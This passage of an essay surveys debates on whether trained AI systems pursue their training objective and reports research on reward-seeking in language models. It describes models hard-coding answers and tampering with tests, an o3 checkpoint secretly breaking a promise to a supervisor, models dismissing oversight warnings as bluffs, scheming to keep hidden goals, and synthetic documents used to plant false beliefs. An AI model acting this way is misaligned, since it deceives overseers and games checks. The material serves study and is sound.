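Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked the reasoning behind such counts in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly targeted the claim that most goals which fit the training would lead a system to deceive its trainers. They objected that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can never generalise. Suppose a network has learned to sort images into ten categories and must now sort 1,000 new ones. The new images can be sorted in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, only one of which is entirely correct. If training picked at random among the functions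 that fit the old images, the network would get about 10% of the new ones right. Real networks do far better, so training does not pick at random.

Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied that one should count the programs or parameter settings a network could end up with, rather than the functions they compute. A simple function can arise from many more parameter settings than a complicated one can, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. It does not show how many of the simple possibilities have the intended goal.

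Some invented numbers show how much the objective's chance of appearing can depend on the length of the proxies' descriptions. Suppose that the chance of a goal appearing halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, and that the objective takes 10 bits. If there are 1,000 proxies of 15 bits each, each one is 1/32 as likely as the objective, but together they are about 31 times as likely, so the objective has a 3% chance. If the 1,000 proxies instead take 25 bits each, the objective's chance rises to 97%.

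Belrose and Pope's example shows that training favours rules that also work on new cases of the same kind. CoinRun agents learned such a rule, since they did well on levels they had never seen. But going right and going for the coin both worked in every new level with the coin at the end, so success there could not show which the agents had learned. Ordinary generalisation is therefore good evidence against counting every function equally, but weak evidence about which simple goal a network will have after a distribution shift. Maier and colleagues, who also argue by counting, acknowledge that a model will generalise correctly if its built-in preferences match the structure of the world. Shah and colleagues say their account cannot predict which goal will appear, only that more than one could.

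### Whether the loss could be the simplest goal

If training finds whichever goal is simplest, that goal might sometimes be the loss itself. Suppose a system trains on many kinds of tasks, each with its own 15-bit proxy, and a general goal of doing whatever scores well takes 200 bits. The proxies for five kinds of tasks take only 75 bits altogether, but the proxies for fifty take 750, which makes the general goal simpler. The general goal would also help with a new kind of task that the system has no proxy for. More varied training could therefore make a system more likely to pursue its score.

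The 200-bit figure is made up, and the real one depends on what the system already knows. A squared error takes one line to write down, but a network that processes pixels can't use it unless it can also represent what counts as an error and how its actions affect that error. Even observing the reward directly may not be enough, since the sphere-visiting agent kept following its partner despite the penalties. A system that pursues its score also has to work out what will score well in each situation, which a system that always runs to the right doesn't need to do.

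For the CoinRun agents, running right was probably much simpler than any idea of reward. A language model that has already learned about training, rewards and its own developers from text might need to learn little more to have reward as a goal.

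## How far natural selection is a guide to gradient descent

The agents that ran past the coin got their proxy from gradient descent, while humans got their love of sugar from natural selection. Both processes make small changes, keep the ones that improve a score, and respond only to how a system scores. Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to expect a similar result from both, while his critics think the differences matter more. The most obvious difference, that natural selection never calculates a slope, is one of the less important ones.

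### Following a slope without calculating it

The earlier machine has one parameter, w, and its loss is (w − 3)². A simple rule can train it by mutation, starting at w = 0. Each mutation adds to w a small random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. The rule keeps the change if the loss does not rise, and otherwise undoes it. Half of the mutations lower w, which raises the loss, so the rule undoes them. The other half raise w by 0.008 on average. The average gain is therefore about 0.004 per mutation, and w gets close to 3 after about 750 mutations.

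With two parameters, the search also moves, on average, in the same direction as gradient descent. Suppose the loss falls by 4 for each unit of the first parameter and by 3 for each unit of the second. A mutation survives if it lowers the loss overall, so a harmful change to one parameter can survive if the change to the other helps more. On average, each attempt raises the first parameter by 0.0032 and the second by 0.0024, the same 4 to 3 ratio as in a gradient descent step.

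Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for any number of parameters. If U is the loss and σ the standard deviation of the mutations, the average change in parameter xᵢ per attempt is

−(σ/√(2π)) × (1/|∇U|) × ∂U/∂xᵢ,

where ∂U/∂xᵢ is the slope for that parameter and |∇U| is the overall steepness, which is 5 in the example. Dividing by the steepness makes the average step equally long on gentle and steep slopes. The search can also accept some harmful mutations, with a probability of e^(−βΔU) when the loss would rise by ΔU, so that a larger β makes it stricter. The average change is then −(βσ²/2) × ∂U/∂xᵢ, which is ordinary gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2.

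Both formulas are exact only as the mutations shrink towards zero, though Whitelam and colleagues also observed the correspondence in simulations with mutations of ordinary size. The formulas describe averages, and a single run is very noisy. In a network with a million parameters, a mutation with σ = 0.01 moves the parameters a distance of about 10, but on average only 0.004 of that is down the slope. The rest is sideways movement, which raises the loss wherever the loss curves upwards, so the mutations have to be much smaller. How much this slows the search depends on how many directions have appreciable curvature, and in a neural network there can be far fewer of these than there are parameters.

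Natural selection meets the theorem's assumptions only loosely. The theorem concerns a single network with a fixed loss, parameters that vary continuously, and mutations equally likely in every direction. Genes, by contrast, are strings of discrete letters, some mutations are more common than others, and an organism's fitness depends on its rivals and predators. Sex also mixes genes from different lineages. The result extends to a population that mixes its genes thoroughly, but only if fitness stays fixed and the population never splits into species.

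The theorem rebuts the objection that blind mutation is a fundamentally different kind of search from gradient descent. But it doesn't imply that the two processes produce the same goals, because they adjust different things. Gradient descent adjusts parameters that directly affect a network's output, while natural selection adjusts genes that affect how a brain grows, and that brain then learns for years before selection acts on the result.

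### The narrow genome

Natural selection can store very little information in the genome. In his conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky estimates that only about 7.5 megabytes of it concern the brain's wiring. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each of one of four kinds, which makes 750 megabytes. He supposes that 90% of this is junk and that a tenth of the rest concerns wiring, though both percentages are rough guesses. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so on these figures the genome has one bit of wiring information for every 1.7 million synapses, and growth and learning have to supply the rest.

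Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over 100,000 times Yudkowsky's figure for brain wiring. Gradient descent also learns faster. Yudkowsky and Soares write that selection on human ancestors could learn only a handful of bits per generation, and that gradient descent can learn much more from a thousand batches of text than selection encodes in a thousand generations.

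Gradient descent can probably specify a goal much more precisely than natural selection can, but only if the score contains the necessary information. Training could change any parameter of the CoinRun agents, yet they learned to run right rather than to get the coin when every level had the coin at the end. More storage would have made no difference, because it helps only when the training situations distinguish between the two goals.

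The extra room also lets a network store many separate habits where a genome would need one general rule. As a "wild guess", Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the language models of 2024 were enormous collections of fairly shallow patterns. Llama has 126 layers with about four steps each, so it can perform only about 500 steps in a row for each piece of text it produces, although billions of calculations run side by side. They admit that this description fits the models of 2025 less well, and a model that writes out its reasoning can perform many more steps in a row. Still, if a network can do well with thousands of habits, it has less need for a single goal, whether the loss or anything else.

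### Lifetimes and training runs

A genome contains instructions for growing a brain that learns, including the circuits that make food rewarding and injury painful, but it doesn't contain a person's opinions or skills. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes therefore compares the genome to the code engineers write to train an AI, and a lifetime of learning to the training run. His example of a trained system is an agent that plays Pac-Man.

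| In biology | Yudkowsky's comparison | Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers writing code |
| Genome | The network's parameters | The training code |
| Learning in a lifetime | Whatever the system learns in use | Gradient descent |
| Adult | Trained system | Trained system |

Byrnes argues that automated search works best for programs that are complicated but quick to run, such as one that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms rely on a few simple principles but can take a supercomputer weeks to run, so people design them by hand instead of trying out millions. Natural selection produced the brain's learning algorithm by trial and error, but Byrnes doubts that anyone will build artificial general intelligence that way.

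Byrnes allows a partial exception for GPT-3, an early language model, which in a sense learns things in its earlier layers and applies them in later ones. Gradient descent produced this ability without anyone designing it. Byrnes did not think this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence, but language models have since become far more capable while still using it, so the exception now looks more important. He expects very difficult problems with inner objectives whichever comparison is right.

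Quintin Pope applies the same idea to human desires in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He treats ancient and modern humans as separate training runs on different data. A modern child's brain starts learning in a world with ice cream, and when she first eats some, her reward circuits respond and make her more likely to want it again. In ordinary distribution shift, engineers train a system in one environment and use the same system in another. Pope therefore thinks the difference between ancient and modern humans is little evidence of how one trained system behaves in a new environment.

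Even if Pope is right, circuits that reward eating ice cream would still count in machine learning as a badly specified reward, and engineers would fix it by no longer rewarding the wrong thing. One of Pope's critics replied that this amounts to telling engineers to use the true reward function. That is sound advice for CoinRun, but nobody knows how to write such a function for human welfare.

If a lifetime is the right comparison, there are billions of examples instead of one, and researchers can still observe them and run experiments. People tend to value the kinds of things they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope thinks that giving this person much greater power would not change that. People's values are much more closely connected to their rewards than to inclusive fitness.

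A brain that learns from reward need not pursue reward. Suppose that pressing a button would stimulate your reward circuits as much as possible but would also kill someone in your family. Pope expects most people to refuse to press it, and he counts this as a misalignment between people and their own reward. Human learning thus also supports the weakest version of Yudkowsky's conclusion. The mismatch is fortunate here, because a person who pursued only reward would press the button.

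Yudkowsky doubts that raising children is a good guide to training AI. He and Alexander discuss a child who steals, gets punished and learns either "don't steal" or "don't get caught". Yudkowsky compares moral learning to the way some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather. Cold will not necessarily thicken the coat of a different species, because the response depends on inborn machinery. An animal needs more of that machinery to adjust its coat to the weather than to grow the same coat in all weather. Likewise, he thinks children can learn real morality because they are born with the machinery for it. He cites the Soviet Union's failure to raise a new kind of human being, though that was not a controlled experiment.

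The same consideration weakens the evidence from billions of humans. They all have nearly the same genome, so they are repeated runs of roughly one learning algorithm with roughly one set of rewards. Pope accepts that a snake with human intelligence would probably learn very different values from a human with the same experiences, because its reward circuits would be different. An AI's rewards may differ from ours even more. Pope once put about 60% of the weight of evidence on human learning, 4% on human evolution and 36% on everything else, but he later moved much of that weight to results from machine learning.

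### Breeding

No one can freely choose what natural selection or childhood rewards. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* that animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thought that if people had been bred to be friendly and accept correction, they would quite likely have both traits, at least up to present human levels of ability. He considered this conclusion much more tentative than Yudkowsky's conclusion from natural selection.

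A January 2026 version of the comparison uses dogs. Over about ten thousand years alongside people, dogs have come to differ from wolves in ways that suit human company, with strong oxytocin responses to human faces, smaller adrenal glands, and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds selected for aggression. Like people, dogs don't pursue inclusive fitness, but breeders never wanted them to. Breeders wanted certain behaviour in the places where dogs lived and worked, and they largely got it.

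Developers have more control than breeders. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear and then for the next generation to grow up, whereas gradient descent can adjust a whole network after every batch of examples. Developers also choose what to reward, which parents cannot do for a child, whose brain may make bullying or cheating feel good even if the parents disapprove.

But even a well-bred dog might not be safe if it became superintelligent. It might replace humans with better owners, who would love dogs more and play with them all day. That would give the dog everything its breeders had bred it to want. No breeder ever had to distinguish between a dog that cares about human welfare and one that wants a good owner, just as nothing in the training mazes separated doors from red things.

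Dogs also don't understand what their breeders are selecting for. An AI that did understand what its developers were selecting for could behave well during training to keep a different goal, like the robot that visited corner A because it wanted to reach corner B later. Breeding therefore gives some reason to expect that developers can get the behaviour they select for, at least in situations they can observe. It is weaker evidence about a system that understands the selection process or has options its ancestors never had.

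### Concepts that no genome had

Pope argues that natural selection could not have made humans pursue inclusive fitness. Selection can act only on traits that vary, and ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so they could not have differed in how much they valued it. Concepts of food and pain were much easier to acquire because the senses provide information about them directly.

A modern language model, by contrast, already has many relevant concepts before its developers start rewarding it for behaving as they want. They first train it to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. That text includes many descriptions of help, flattery and deceit, along with discussions of how companies train language models. The model can explain inclusive fitness, and it can describe its developers' intentions, which they sometimes set out in a document. Later training only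 has to connect one of these concepts to the model's choices.

A language model can understand the objective before developers start training its behaviour. Humans had their drives for millions of years before anyone worked out what natural selection favoured, and that ignorance explains much of why they didn't evolve to pursue inclusive fitness itself. The fact that people who now understand inclusive fitness still don't pursue it is therefore weak evidence about what such a model will do.

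But the model also has concepts of the wrong goals. Suppose people compare pairs of answers to 1,000 questions, and in ten cases they prefer a confident mistake to the truth. A model that aims to be helpful gives the preferred answer 990 times, while one that aims for approval gives it 1,000 times. If the two concepts are equally easy to connect to behaviour, training will favour approval over the helpfulness the developers wanted.

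Having a concept also doesn't make a model act on it. After pretraining alone, a model can write a villain's lines as readily as a nurse's. Later training can change how the model behaves. Chatbots trained to support people in distress often recognise an irrational belief and gently question it, but they sometimes confirm a user's delusion instead, which may be what the user would rather hear.

In item 19 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that there is no known way to use losses and rewards to make a system's goals point at particular things in the world. He allows that this can happen by accident, as it partly did in humans. Pretraining should make it easier, because the model already represents many of those things. But developers would still have to find out whether they have connected the model's behaviour to helpfulness or to approval.

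### Late and sudden failure

Yudkowsky also uses human history to predict when a mismatch will appear. In item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, he argues that a fast gain in abilities may break many of the conditions for alignment at about the same time. In his account, humans became much more capable over about 50,000 years. Farming began some 40,000 years into that period, and even then human behaviour did not immediately diverge from inclusive fitness. It diverged later, when people very quickly acquired contraception and other technology, reflected on themselves far more, and let culture shape more of what they did.

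Natural selection has had almost no time to respond to recent inventions such as the contraceptive pill. The roughly 400 human generations since farming began 10,000 years ago are enough for a 1% advantage to multiply the odds of a gene variant by more than fifty. In the two or three generations since the pill, the same advantage would have raised the odds by only 2 or 3%. If an AI's abilities grew as quickly relative to its training, tests of earlier versions might give little warning. Soares calls it a "sharp left turn" when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not.

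In his essay, Pope agrees that human abilities grew suddenly but attributes this to a peculiarity of evolution. He supposes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one update in that time. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, each generation built on the last. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learned survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genome.

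AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, not into millions of short ones whose results they throw away, so they don't waste learning on this scale. Some training methods have an inner and an outer learning process, and Pope cites one that used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner process as on the outer. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner process and got about the same performance. Pope concludes that AI has no billionfold supply of unused learning that a small change could make available.

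He thinks AI could still advance very quickly if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. But he expects alignment methods to mostly survive such advances, because the ones in use have survived earlier changes in how engineers build and train models. A method based on human ratings might need new settings after a change of architecture, but it would still be useful. This is a reasonable prediction about whether engineers can apply a method to the next model, but Item 15 is about whether a goal learned under one set of options will still lead to good behaviour when the system acquires new ones.

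Critics have also questioned Pope's history. Whales and chimpanzees pass on some of what they learn, so culture alone cannot explain why only humans advanced so far. Pope's conclusion that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI progress is also very strong. By the same standard, we would have to discard almost any historical comparison once someone had explained how the original event happened.

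Another reply is that a sudden change doesn't require a billionfold difference in speed. A system may only need to learn or act faster than its developers can correct it. Some readers of Pope's essay thought that language models had moved in this direction by reasoning at length before they answer, which resembles a short lifetime of thought inside a slower training process. A defender of Pope answered that training can respond to what the model wrote while reasoning, whereas selection cannot copy an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps what it knows about human values from one problem to the next. These differences are real, but they help only if developers can understand the reasoning and intervene in time.

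Pope's argument is much stronger against the timing in item 15 than against the possibility of a mismatch between the training objective and the learned goal. The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal without culture or a billionfold reserve of learning.

### Whether the genome matters only when it is convenient

In item 15, Yudkowsky predicts that people will "rationalize" reasons why human evolution doesn't apply to gradient descent, such as gradient descent having less of an information bottleneck. He thinks these people are ignoring the only observed case of an outer optimiser producing general intelligence. Yet in *Deep Differences*, he and Soares use the same bottleneck to explain why AIs will not acquire human-like kindness.

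Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive. Because the genome is small, the simplest way for natural selection to make people look like good friends was to make them actually care about their friends. Honesty spread partly because the genome couldn't hold full instructions for lying, and because people needed to look honest before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns in a model, so it has less need for real friendship as a shortcut and can produce friendly conversation without it.

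The two claims can both be true. A mismatch arises because several goals score equally well in training, which can happen however much information the parameters hold. The amount of storage may then affect which of those goals the system acquires. If one thousand-sided die lands on 412, a second will probably land on neither 412 nor 7. If 7 stands for the training objective and 412 for human-like kindness, Yudkowsky and Soares do not contradict themselves by expecting AIs to miss both.

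They can also point out that even natural selection does not usually produce kindness. Lions routinely kill other lions' cubs, and many other animals do something similar. The prediction that an AI will have some goal other than its loss is compatible with a huge number of outcomes, far more than the prediction that it will have human-like kindness. It should therefore be more likely to hold under a different optimiser.

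But this argument assumes that training doesn't favour any particular goal. Training might favour the objective, particularly in a model that already understands it. Yudkowsky's own explanation of the human case also depends partly on ancestral animals being born without certain knowledge. A language model can acquire a great deal of such knowledge before its goals form, which may affect whether those goals differ from the objective, as well as how they differ.

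Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the extra storage also makes the network less likely to learn the objective, since a network with room for thousands of habits can score well without any general goal. That would be consistent, but it is an argument about how gradient descent works, and so is the argument that the extra storage is good news. Item 15 gives no reason to consider such arguments when they predict unkind AIs but disregard them when they predict aligned ones. If observed results always outweighed arguments about mechanisms, human evolution would also be evidence for kindness, because the one process known to have produced general intelligence also produced a good deal of kindness.

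How much weight the human case deserves depends on how similar natural selection and gradient descent are in the respects that matter. Laplace's rule gives a two-thirds chance of failure after one failure, but it assumes that both cases come from the same distribution. Suppose a reader thinks there is only a one in four chance that they do, and would keep a one-half estimate of failure if they don't. The reader's overall estimate is then ¼ × ⅔ + ¾ × ½, or about 54%. This is the chance of failing to instil the objective at all, not the chance of a catastrophe. A few results from language models could easily change the estimate more than human evolution does.

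## Whether language models come to pursue their reward

Language models learn about training and rewards from text, so they could start trying to score well. Researchers disagreed in 2022 about whether this would happen, and by 2026 they had begun to measure it.

### Two predictions from 2022

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents trained with reward will not, by default, come to value it above everything else. He reasoned that reward strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded action. If an agent earns reward for putting litter in a bin, training strengthens whatever in the network noticed the litter and steered towards the bin. The agent need not have thought about reward, so it ends up with habits and interests that concern litter and bins. Thoughts about reward would grow stronger only if they had themselves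 led to rewarded actions.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described how thoughts about reward could lead to rewarded actions. Her 2022 report, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, considers a hypothetical model that learns many tasks from human ratings and comes to understand how its own training works. Because the raters make mistakes, hiding a flaw sometimes scores better than admitting it. A model that works out what the raters will reward therefore scores higher than one that is simply honest, so training favours what Cotra calls playing the training game. She leaves open whether such a model would value the score for its own sake or as a means to something else.

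The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. Turner's argument allows for reward-seeking where thinking about reward has led to higher reward in training, and Cotra gives reasons to expect that it will do so often. Much depends on the number of training tasks where a model can score higher by thinking about the grader, the program or person that assigns the score, than by thinking about the task.

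### What the score selects for

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research put both predictions into one framework in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They reason that a pattern of thought survives training when its effects lead training to keep it. To identify these patterns, they draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

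An agent that fixes bugs might earn reward when a set of tests passes. Its edits affect whether the code works, which affects whether the tests pass. The test results determine the reward, and the reward determines how much influence the pattern of thought behind the edits will have in the released model. That influence then affects what happens in the world. The edits can also make the tests pass without making the code work, if the agent writes the expected answers into the code.

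A pattern can gain influence while aiming at quite different points on this graph:

- Fitness-seekers aim at the influence itself or at something just before it. The most familiar kind is the reward-seeker, which aims at reward.
- Schemers aim at something that comes later, such as a long-term goal they could advance once released, and they need influence to get there.
- Kludges are bundles of proxies from earlier in the graph, such as working code, passing tests and satisfied users, together with habits for special cases.

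An invented example shows why the score cannot distinguish between these. Suppose working code passes the tests in 90 of 100 training tasks. In the other 10, the tests contain an error, and only a hard-coded answer passes.

| What the agent pursues | Training tasks passed | What it does in use, where nobody scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Working code only | 90 | Writes working code |
| Reward | 100 | Hard to say, since there is no reward to pursue |
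| A long-term goal that needs influence | 100 | Works towards that goal when it can |
| Working code, plus a habit of hard-coding when a test looks wrong | 100 | Writes working code, and sometimes hard-codes |

Training will tend to replace the agent that pursues only working code, but it does not favor any one of the other three. Which of them emerges depends on how easily the network can build each one and which one training reaches first. The same was true of the agents that could run right or seek the coin.

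An action can also earn reward without leading to influence. If the developers notice hard-coding and discard the model, a reward-seeker has still received its reward, but an agent that wanted influence after release has failed and should have avoided hard-coding. The framework also leaves out anything a system might come to want by reflecting on its own motives, and such reflection could matter more than selection does.

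### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

To find out what a model pursues, researchers have to change something other than its score. The most thorough attempt is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They change those beliefs and watch what the model does.

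Capable models often suspect a trick when a prompt states something meant to change their beliefs. When Højmark and colleagues told GPT-5.5 that a grader and the user wanted different things, in one example it took the contrast for a test and sided with the user. They instead used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides, all written as though some false claim were true. One of these documents is a transcript of a company meeting in which OpenAI's leadership treats double quotation marks as a matter of core values. The documents describe only what each party prefers, because the model could simply have imitated any descriptions of how AI models behave.

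For their main experiments, Højmark and colleagues chose aspects of coding style that don't affect whether a program works. A Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension, put text in single or double quotation marks, and write code that catches errors or stops when one occurs.

Early trials that gave a model only one party's preference did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and started using comprehensions. A model that learns what the grader likes might similarly assume that users like it too. The final design therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure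 is

grader gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions),

where R is the share of programs that use comprehensions.

Suppose each copy follows the grader in a share g of its answers, follows users in a share d, and uses comprehensions at its usual rate b in the rest. The first copy then uses comprehensions at a rate of g + (1 − g − d)b and the second at a rate of d + (1 − g − d)b, so the gap is g − d. With g = 0.5, d = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the rates are 68% and 38%, and the gap is 30 points. A gap of zero could therefore come from a model that ignores both the grader and users or from one that follows each equally often.

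### Checking the method on known cases

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters. They had trained one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On comprehensions, for instance, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points. In three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version still slightly favoured the grader. The method may have been right about this, because the original model already leaned that way and the user-pleasing version had learned its training target least thoroughly of the three.

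Redwood Research supplied two models for a harder check. It had trained both on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by tampering with the tests. This cheating, called reward hacking, does not require any interest in reward, because a model might only have learned a trick such as skipping difficult tests. But on comprehensions, the average grader gap was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, against 33 in the original. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original. Redwood had independently judged that the gpt-oss-120b version had absorbed its training more deeply. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so training on particular cheats seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general.

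### The grader's growing influence on o3

The main subject was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints, or versions saved at different stages of training, from a long run of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities. None had received safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each pairing of grader, users, leadership and EU law on each of the three style choices in each direction. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

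On average, the grader gained influence relative to each of the other parties between the earliest and latest checkpoints, and the estimated probability that these increases were real rounds to 1. Pairings without the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to whatever the documents described. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, Højmark and colleagues estimated only a 17% probability that the grader had gained influence relative to users.

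They also ran a test about honesty instead of style. In this test, a model needs a restricted tool to finish its coding task, and can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
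|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. On the simple mixture above, a gap of 78 points means that the late checkpoint followed the grader at least 78% of the time. In one example, its reasoning included a statement that the leadership treated any lie as a failure, then one that graders usually check whether the tests pass. It made the promise and broke it without telling anyone.

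The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the same 87% rate before it saw any documents. The documents about a grader that rewards finishing therefore changed little, perhaps because they matched what the model already assumed. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty had a large effect and made the model keep its promise, even though they also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. A similar contrast appeared in a task that pressured the model to falsify a regulatory report.

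### Other explanations for the gap

A later checkpoint might simply have made better use of the documents. All four checkpoints could state the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked, but the late one mentioned the documents more often while reasoning about a task. On ten of the task sets, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, it mentioned them about 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled what one of the parties wanted. The increase remained, but this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets. The filter also mostly selected answers in which the reasoning was already about the grader, because the recalled preference was almost always the grader's.

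The tendency to keep thinking of the grader and forget the user may itself be part of reward-seeking, because the model may have learned to care what the grader thinks. One version of gpt-oss-120b aimed to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents about both the leadership's preferences and those of EU law, it could say what EU law preferred only 27% of the time, although it learned the same fact perfectly when the documents about the leadership were left out.

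Højmark and colleagues also considered whether it is harder to believe that company leaders have a policy on quotation marks than that graders check coding style. A model with more experience of being graded might find this difference even greater. They asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents seemed on a scale from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's ratings were slightly lower, by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and the drop was roughly equal for all parties. The researchers consider this weak evidence, because a model's stated opinion of a document may differ from how deeply it absorbed the content. Believability is less of a concern in the honesty test, since company leaders would be expected to want honesty.

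Training on such documents may not give a model deep beliefs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to stop models that learn to cheat on tests, a form of reward hacking, from also misbehaving in unrelated ways. About 56,000 synthetic documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but the unrelated misbehaviour appeared anyway. A small gap might therefore only mean that the model never properly absorbed the belief. This is a poor explanation for a gap of 78 points, but it could account for some of the weak results on other tasks.

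The evidence also comes from a single training run of one model, on mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably, and they doubt that it will keep working on models capable enough to notice that someone has implanted a belief.

### Hints about reward against direct instructions

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler experiment on checkpoints from the same kind of training. The prompt contains an instruction to give one kind of number, odd or even, and a tag hinting that the other kind will earn reward. By the end of reinforcement learning, the model followed the hint over the instruction more often than it had early on, and more often than the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

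When the researchers renamed the tag "cost" or "loss", the model stopped following the hint, while "score" and "grade" worked increasingly well over the course of training. This suggests that the model wasn't following the hint merely because it was so conspicuous that it seemed meant to be used. The late checkpoint even decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt explained that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. Warnings that people would check its answers reduced the behaviour but didn't end it, and the model sometimes reasoned that the threat was a bluff.

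Højmark and colleagues reproduced the effect with a prompt in which a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint answered 4. But when they tried to use conflicts of this kind to compare checkpoints, the gaps did not grow from the early checkpoint to the late one, and in many comparisons they shrank. The late checkpoint was generally less responsive to instructions in its prompt, and more of its reasoning was about the purpose of the test. Experiments like this can show that a model sometimes does what a grader rewards instead of what the user asked, but they are a poor guide to how strong that tendency is.

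### Reasoning about graders

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines the late checkpoints' reasoning about what tests were for. They borrow the term metagaming from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. A language model metagames when it reasons about how someone might be scoring or monitoring it, even though nothing in the scenario prompts it to.

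During part of o3's reinforcement learning, metagaming became more common in tests of both ability and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that the scenario looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment tasks. In the task about falsifying records, metagaming increased even though the reasoning stayed about the same length. Successful cheating remained very rare throughout the training environments, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to metagame by being rewarded for cheating.

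Metagaming did not reliably change what the model did. In one task, a model fills in a private survey and then must give a copy to a safety board that can refuse it upgrades. The model's reasoning about oversight and reward increased greatly over training, but its share of dishonest answers ended close to where it started. The model could also be wrong about what a grader would score well. For instance, it could correctly recognise an alignment test and then conclude that it should follow every instruction.

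Safety training had mixed effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in the record-falsification task fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. Metagaming barely changed in a task about a software problem with no solution. In a task where a high score would stop the model from being deployed, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Metagaming was rare outside tests, with confirmed examples in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

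Anthropic has looked for similar reasoning that its models do not write down. According to the summary of Højmark and colleagues' study on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the activity associated with graders. The model's training reward fell and its behaviour changed, mainly in habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. This suggests the model was using information about graders, but Højmark and colleagues rightly treat it as evidence of awareness, not as a measurement of what the model was pursuing.

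As Højmark and colleagues report, the AI evaluation organisation METR found in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

### For its own sake or as a means

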